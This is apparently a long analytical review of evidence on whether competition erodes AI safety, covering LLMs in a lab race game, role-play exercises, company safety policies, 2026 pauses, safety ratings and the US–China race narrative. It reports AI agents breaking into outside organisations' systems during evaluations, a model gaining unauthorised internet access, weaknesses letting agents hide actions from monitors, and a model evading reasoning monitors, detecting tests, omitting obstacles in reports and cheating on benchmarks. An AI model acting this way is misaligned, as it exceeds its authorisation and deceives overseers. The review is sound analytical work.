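| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. Pham and colleagues also sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while 52 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. If a researcher used this model in place of people to test a policy that made rivals' safety visible, the policy might seem useless only because the model responded little to its rival.

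Averages can also hide differences within one model's play. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, but it did so almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its rival was a copy of the same model facing the same risk, and the two nearly always made the same choice. The model may therefore have been responding only to the risk level, even though it appeared to be responding to its rival.

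A model can choose a permitted move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and much smaller model than Claude Opus 5, on the rules and the state of play. Across 685 answers, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the comparison, so its failures don't show that those models misunderstood the game, but the researchers didn't show that they understood it either.

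They also found the wording of the task could change how Qwen played. In one test, they described the same race through different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Some stories changed Qwen's choices when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Which letter stood for which move should not affect a player that understood the payoffs.

Instructions had an even larger effect on the other models. The researchers described a company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Across the models that received the full range of descriptions, moving from the most cautious to the least raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no relationship with how they played. Researchers may therefore learn more from these models about the effect of a prompt than about how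 competition affects decision-makers.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results can't show whether danger rises as competitors join, as many formal models predict, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. The researchers also ran only ten races for each combination of AI model, risk level and number of players.

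### Role-play with experts

Role-play exercises let players negotiate, spy on each other and break promises, none of which is possible in these races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which stands for two years, the teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions and divide their research resources among AI projects. They can act openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

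The most advanced AI in the game changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, another dice roll usually determines whether it is safe, and an unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 of the 43 sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until the end. Governments were slow to respond, and some worried about misinformation while companies were already automating jobs on a large scale. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them.

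No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every session. Many players already knew about the risks, so ignorance is unlikely to explain this. But the game has a final turn, so a team that waits may lose its only chance to win, and the players don't have to live with any disaster that follows. A real developer that delays a release can usually release the system later.

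The facilitator can also influence how a session ends. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an earlier version of the game with few rules, in which outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or beliefs about how AI and politics work. Later versions had more rules, but the designers' beliefs shaped those too. The designers built the game so that companies would outrun any government that didn't plan ahead, so it was to be expected that governments usually fell behind. A US team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or the courts, which helps explain why nationalisation was easier for China. When teams made an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each of them whether it wanted to cheat.

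The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the study. The three had exchanged impressions throughout those years, and they completed records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams in Chinese roles usually acted more consistently to reduce the risk of catastrophe than teams in American roles. But none of the in-person sessions took place in China, so this may reflect how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government.

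Role-play still has advantages over asking experts for predictions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much more accurately than people who only tried to imagine the other side's position. Intelligence Rising may therefore help governments notice a threat they had overlooked, such as an attack by a rival that is about to lose the race. But the number of sessions that ended in an attack is not a good estimate of how likely a real attack is, because the designers decided what each team could gain from attacking.

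### From a £2 prize to boards and governments

The people in the laboratory race were on average 28 years old, played alone and competed for £2. A company's board can spend months on a decision, take legal advice and risk other people's money. Higher stakes might make directors more careful than the players were but would also make winning more attractive, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

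The private risk in the game resembles the risk in some decisions that boards face. A faulty product can ruin the company that releases it and leave its rivals better off, so coming second can be better. In a five-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe each expect 6 units. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then always chooses Unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps 8.6 units for certain.

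Coming second doesn't protect a competitor if the winner's AI harms everyone, and the formal models disagree about whether that danger would make rivals hold back. Intelligence Rising includes this shared risk, and its teams still raced, but it has no comparison group with private risk. Researchers could test whether the type of risk changes behavior by randomly assigning pairs in the laboratory race to shared or private risk.

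Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency, monitoring and credible commitments could reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe choices. Their experiment doesn't test this, because every player could already see everything the rival had done. This may have reassured some players whose rival played Safe, and led others to copy a rival that played Unsafe. Governments usually know much less about each other's AI projects, so they may not respond as the players did.

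## What AI companies have done under competition

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, it was giving some testers only a few days with its newest models, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it needed less time because it had automated many of its tests. That may well be true, since the shorter testing time alone doesn't show whether the company dropped any tests.

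The launch of GPT-4o is better evidence because it involved a rival. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to draw attention away from Google, and that safety staff had little more than a week for their tests. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. These accounts come largely from unnamed staff, but a launch date chosen to beat a competitor is about the closest public reporting comes to showing that rivalry shortened a safety test.

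### Late safety reports

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. In 2023 Google and OpenAI promised the White House to publish these documents for significant new models. Both companies sometimes published them late, as did xAI.

| Model | Released | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
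| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |

Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. When a report came late, the public used the model for three to six weeks before outsiders could read about its tests, though the tests themselves may not have been late.

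OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in the last row, came out on the day of the model's release, even though OpenAI and Anthropic were competing at least as hard in November 2026 as in 2025. This does not fit easily with the idea that competition steadily reduces disclosure. However, a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish such reports, which could explain the better timing without any change in the companies' own priorities.

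### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would add little to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

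OpenAI's clause rests on the sound but incomplete argument that a refusal by its model protects few people if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. But the clause also ties a careful developer's standard to that of the most careless one. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up cuts its safety to just below what the leader can match. Under OpenAI's clause, a careful company may cut its safeguards to just above those of a reckless rival, so the rival still roughly determines everyone's level of safeguards.

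Anthropic's change went further. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals, saying that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results and that American politics had turned against regulation.

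A company that pauses only when it is well ahead is behaving like the leader in Armstrong's model, which can choose complete safety only if its lead is large enough. But such leads are rare. The leader in Epoch AI's index changes so often that a developer waiting for a significant lead may never pause.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. According to 민's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026), an article in a Korean daily, the institute feared that each retreat would push other firms to lower their standards.

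Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also dropped earlier bans on military use and began to seek defence work, which xAI and the French developer Mistral were already seeking. They may have been imitating rivals, or they may have been attracted by the military's large budget. Anthropic still kept some limits. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result.

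These policies are the best evidence in this section that competition affects safety, because the companies themselves cite their rivals in the text. But a company might blame competition for a decision it made for revenue, because competition is the more respectable reason.

### The pauses of 2026

By early summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that all these statements depended on other companies and countries stopping at the same time, and that nobody had offered to go first. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work without waiting for others.

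AI companies' own systems have now caused harm. Between 11 and 13 July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems during its own evaluations. OpenAI has since reviewed its agents' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

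| | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its next model could reach the company's "critical" level of cyber capability | Training of its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Products already on sale, and preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
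| Anthropic, August | Its own models' breaches of outside systems | Cyber evaluations by outsiders, and the riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | Products already on sale, and the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access on 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Products already on sale, and security tests carried out by AI agents |

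*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety when it paused in August. According to Business Standard, OpenAI later concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. Anthropic described its own pause in a post on 31 August, the day before it released Fable 5.1.

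OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, after cutting its models off from the internet and fixing weaknesses that its agents had found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had themselves found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the repairs.

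Meta's delay has the weakest evidence of these cases. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had held back a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. This account comes from the company's own chief executive, and a company may also delay a model because it isn't good enough yet.

OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, add up to 25 days, or about half the time that a typical model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Neither pause stopped it from selling anything. Its main rivals didn't visibly slow down in return. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Both companies must have prepared those launches long before, so the timing is weak evidence of how they would respond to a six-month pause.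 But the rivals' behavior doesn't match Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm keeps to a slower pace because its rival does too.

Some restraint came earlier, without an accident to prompt it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations because the model could find security flaws. It released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June. The US Commerce Department suspended that version within days on national-security grounds. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the government lifted the ban on 30 June. From April to June, Anthropic chose to hold back a product it could have sold, but the government imposed the later suspension.

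### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It dropped the plan in late September after internal tests found problems with safety and with how the model handled tasks, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

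This is the strongest single case against the claim that companies always give in to competition. OpenAI held back a finished model even though a rival was about to sell shares to the public and OpenAI had a new funding round of its own to raise. But customers did not wait long. OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later, depending on the intended day. In the meantime, customers could use GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. Holding back a small update is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a whole generation.

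It is hard to tell whether the delay made the product safer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new models mainly as better and cheaper at professional work. But the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a system does what its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This is similar to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1 on this point, since the card compares it with the older GPT-6.

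In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI itself. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting all this plainly, but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when they matter most. He also argues that scores that stay level while the problems get harder amount to falling behind.

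OpenAI delayed a release over safety, then released a model with some of the same weaknesses, which it described openly. A company under no pressure might have waited longer, or it might have decided, as OpenAI did, that stronger monitoring made up for what it could not fix in the model.

### What safety ratings measure

The AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to compare developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) publishes it twice a year, hoping that the risk public grades pose to companies' reputations will offset the pressure to favour profit over safety. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, on the American scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

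| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
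| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got worse, three stayed level and Meta improved. This only slightly supports the idea of a race to the bottom. OpenAI's fall is due to rounding, as its score of 2.28 is just short of a C+, and the institute added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions.

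The developers with the most capable models also have the best grades in the Index. Armstrong's model would predict this, since leaders can be cautious while laggards have to take risks. But rich companies can also pay for more safety researchers and for people to write up their work, and both earn credit in the Index whether or not companies are racing.

The grades are based mostly on what companies choose to publish, and the institute says it cannot verify their claims. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and answering is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed the kind of ban on superintelligence that the institute wants, so a company can score lower for disagreeing with the institute. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach of developing open models. eWeek's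 *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

The biggest gap is that the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach and what followed. In early December the institute still listed the summer edition as its latest, so no published grade yet reflects the pauses.

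Tests of the models themselves produce different rankings. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300.

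In December the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. On one that measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked near the bottom, in 62.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and followed them 2.3 percent of the time. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". That could work for faults that customers can see and measure, but it would also reward developers for training to the benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate also looks less reassuring because OpenAI found that the model increasingly detects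 when it is being tested.

### What experts expect from competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

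The experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of leading to catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 7 percent chance with pragmatic, affordable efforts to reduce the risk. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a smaller proportion, from 21.5 to 12 percent. The experts apparently think competition is one of the easier dangers to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues did not tell them which measures to imagine, so different experts may have had very different ones in mind.

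The experts' scores can't settle whether competition makes AI less safe, because the question assumed that it does. The definition they were given describes a race that increases the risk that developers "release unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert who believed that competition improves safety could say so only by giving a low score. The threshold for catastrophe is also low for such a rich industry. Technology shares lost far more than that after the third-quarter results of 2026, and an expert might or might not have counted a loss of that kind.

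The respondents may also be unusually worried. Some nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The 16.6 percent figure is best read as a sign that many specialists took the danger seriously well before the incidents of 2026, not as a measurement of the danger.

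### What departing staff say

Staff know more than outside experts about what happens before a release, and some have left in protest. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, where he had worked on the main stage of training models. He had previously done similar work at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His former colleague Jon Benton had quit shortly before and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

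Coxon's statement deserves some weight because it cost him money. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left before his stock options vested. Anthropic went public about ten weeks later. He also had inside knowledge of both companies he accused. But he gave only a judgement about where they are heading. He did not point to a test that Anthropic skipped or a warning that it overruled because of OpenAI, and without such details his statement can't show how rivalry affected any particular decision.

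Employees who stayed have said similar things. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but he believes the company is trying its best. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Senior employees rarely say such things about products their companies are still selling, though a sceptic might reply that these warnings also advertise how powerful the products are.

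Resignations are a biased sample in both directions. Someone who left satisfied has no reason to post about it, while someone who left unhappy may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The AI Safety Index faults Meta for enforcing such an agreement. So the number of public protests can't be used to compare companies, and silence from former staff isn't evidence that a company has no problems.

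### Would they have done the same without rivals?

Even without competitors, OpenAI might have tested its models for less time in 2025, because automated tests are cheaper than human testers and every month of delay costs revenue. Its engineers might also have made the configuration error that let a model reach the internet in September 2026. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations for its own breaches too. Hurry makes such mistakes more likely, but a founder's ambition or a lender's deadline can rush a company as easily as a rival can. The GPT-4o launch is harder to explain without competition, because OpenAI would have had little reason to choose that week if not for Google's conference.

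Changed beliefs explain much of what the companies did. In 2023, when models could not yet act coherently by themselves, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw little sense in slowing down. By September 2026 he was calling on the whole industry to slow down, because newer systems had provided much more evidence of what they could do and how they could fail. Business Standard cites this evidence as part of the reason rival executives came to agree. Changed beliefs also fit the timing of the pauses, which followed incidents rather than a change in the number of competitors. But they don't rule out the influence of competition, since a company may learn that its product is dangerous and still feel unable to stop for long.

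In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards fell short, citing its competitors. In August it paused some of its work, although its competitors were as close as ever. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide to what it did next. The two decisions look more consistent in light of who would be harmed by going ahead. The August breaches had already happened, the victims were known, and customers or courts might hold Anthropic responsible. The old pledge dealt with a danger that everyone would share and that might never arrive, and it could have stopped the company for years. The 2026 cases suggest that developers will pause briefly over a risk to themselves but won't promise to stop indefinitely over a risk that everyone shares. This is only a hypothesis, since the evidence covers two companies and a few months, but most of the formal models would predict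 it.

If competition is what prevents an AI company from being more careful, the company should welcome rules that also bind its rivals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. A company can have honest objections to the details of a bill, but if it opposes every version, it is hard to believe that competition alone is holding it back.

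Public release dates don't show whether a company timed a launch around a rival's plans. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within about a week of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed on 12 November, and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI may have timed the release deliberately. But when the lead changes hands every couple of months, most launches will fall close to something a competitor has done, whatever the reason for the date.

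AI companies hold the records that could settle whether competition shortened testing. For each model, the most useful would be the original testing schedule, the schedule staff actually followed, and the date managers learned of a rival's plans. If testing time shrank only after such news, it would be hard to blame anything but competition. If it shrank just as much when budgets were tight or a model was running late, competition would matter less than it seems. Requests for more time, and managers' reasons for refusing them, would also help. Early drafts of the safety policies would show whether the passages about competitors came first or were added to justify a decision already made.

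Lawsuits may make some of this public. Families who blame chatbots for relatives' suicides have sued OpenAI and Google, and one suit against OpenAI alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to beat Google. Courts can compel companies to hand over internal messages in such cases. METR and Redwood's pilot review shows that a developer can also let outsiders look at its internal systems without a court order, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has begun to allow evaluators some form of place inside the company. It is unclear whether they will see launch schedules as well as models. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can judge how safe it is, but not whether the company would have made it safer without a close competitor.

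## Is it an arms race? Studies of the race narrative

American AI companies say they can't slow down because they are competing with China as well as with each other. The race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a race for AI that one of them must win, has become a standard argument in Washington for supporting the industry and against regulating it. Critics raise four objections, each of which could be right even if the others are wrong: AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, the race has no finish line, China isn't racing toward AGI, and talk of a race can start one.

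### A general-purpose technology

Heather Roff argued in *The Frame Problem* (2019) that AI is not a weapon and that "arms race" is the wrong term for competition that is mostly civilian research. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, reached a similar conclusion in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually use the term when rivals' military spending grows unusually fast, and Scharre found that spending on military AI was far too small to qualify.

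Later budgets support his argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The request more than doubled, but it was still only about 0.2 percent of the total 2024 defence request of about $842 billion. The AI figure probably misses AI inside other programmes, but even ten times as much would be only about 2 percent.

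The objection is less reassuring than it was in 2019. General-purpose models that can attack computer systems, such as Anthropic's Mythos and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, worsen the security dilemma between states even though nobody designed them as weapons. Scharre himself worried that armed forces would rush AI into use without testing it properly because they feared being second. So "arms race" is a poor description of the spending, but AI can still create some of the dangers of an arms race.

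### A race without a finish line

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, objects to the idea of a single finish line and victor. He argues that the two countries are following different paths to AI leadership. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* adds that none of the competing governments or companies has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

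The American government's view of the race has changed. Many of Biden's officials feared that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others permanently. Several of President Trump's advisers disagreed. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said that America would win if the world ran on its technology instead of China's. Nobody can win that contest permanently, since customers can switch suppliers. Yet Trump's White House later signed the Accord on Super Intelligence.

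Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, makes a different objection in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). She accepts that somebody may reach very powerful AI first but doubts that they would win anything, because the AI itself might win instead. She compares the competitors to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. They could all reach it by walking carefully, but one may run for fear that another will, breaking the ice under everyone.

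The critics are right that competition to sell AI products has no finish line. The lead in Epoch AI's index changes hands often, and losing it has not put any of the main developers out of business. But AI that builds better AI might turn a short lead into a permanent one, which would give the race a finish line. People disagree about this because they make different predictions about the technology, and studying the word "race" can't tell us which prediction is correct.

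### Who spread the narrative, and what they wanted

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace the history of the race narrative in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Liu tells much of the same history in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The history begins in July 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the coming contest with the space race. That same year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

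Companies soon used the same argument against regulation. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he warned that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Defence companies used the argument to ask for government spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told members of the House that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir, a software company that made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

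People who feared AI itself also spread the narrative. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global catastrophes, supported two of the research centres that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. Influential people in Washington came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that its first owner would keep a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei argued in 2024 that a group of democracies should build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, called for a trillion-dollar building programme to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, so Liu had little to gain from including it in this history.

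| Date | Who cited the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | Few limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI |
| 2022 | The Biden administration | Limits on China's access to advanced chips |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests |
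| 2025 | David Sacks | An end to Biden's executive order on AI |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | Nvidia | More freedom to sell chips abroad |

To win the race, the Biden administration wanted to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia wanted to expand them. One explanation is that people use the race narrative as a slogan for whatever they already want. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that mentioning China could get anything done. But people who believe the race is real can also disagree about how to win it.

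*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) groups the recurring claims in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. One group is "AI nationalism", the idea that American values depend on American companies developing AI freely. Industry witnesses made this argument, and several senators then adopted it. The senators may have been persuaded, or the witnesses may have chosen an argument they knew senators already liked.

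Documents can show who made a claim, when, and which policy they wanted, but they are less reliable as evidence of motive. The New Yorker's account of Altman is unusual because it includes the judgement of someone who heard the pitch. A history built from examples also can't show how often companies used the argument, or whether it changed a vote. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky ways. Most importantly, a study of American statements about China can't show what China is doing.

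Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough for repression on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic would benefit if Washington held back its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the warning about repression false. Nvidia disagrees with Anthropic and would benefit from the opposite policy. These interests are a good reason to check both companies' claims, but they can't settle which company is correct. The critics have commitments too. Several favour stronger regulation or cooperation with China, and both would be easier to defend if the threat were exaggerated.

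### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win the AI race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that a country should remove safety rules to gain speed, build a lead, and write better rules later from a position of strength. Abiri rejects the three assumptions he thinks the policy depends on: that the lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the country will be safer as a result.

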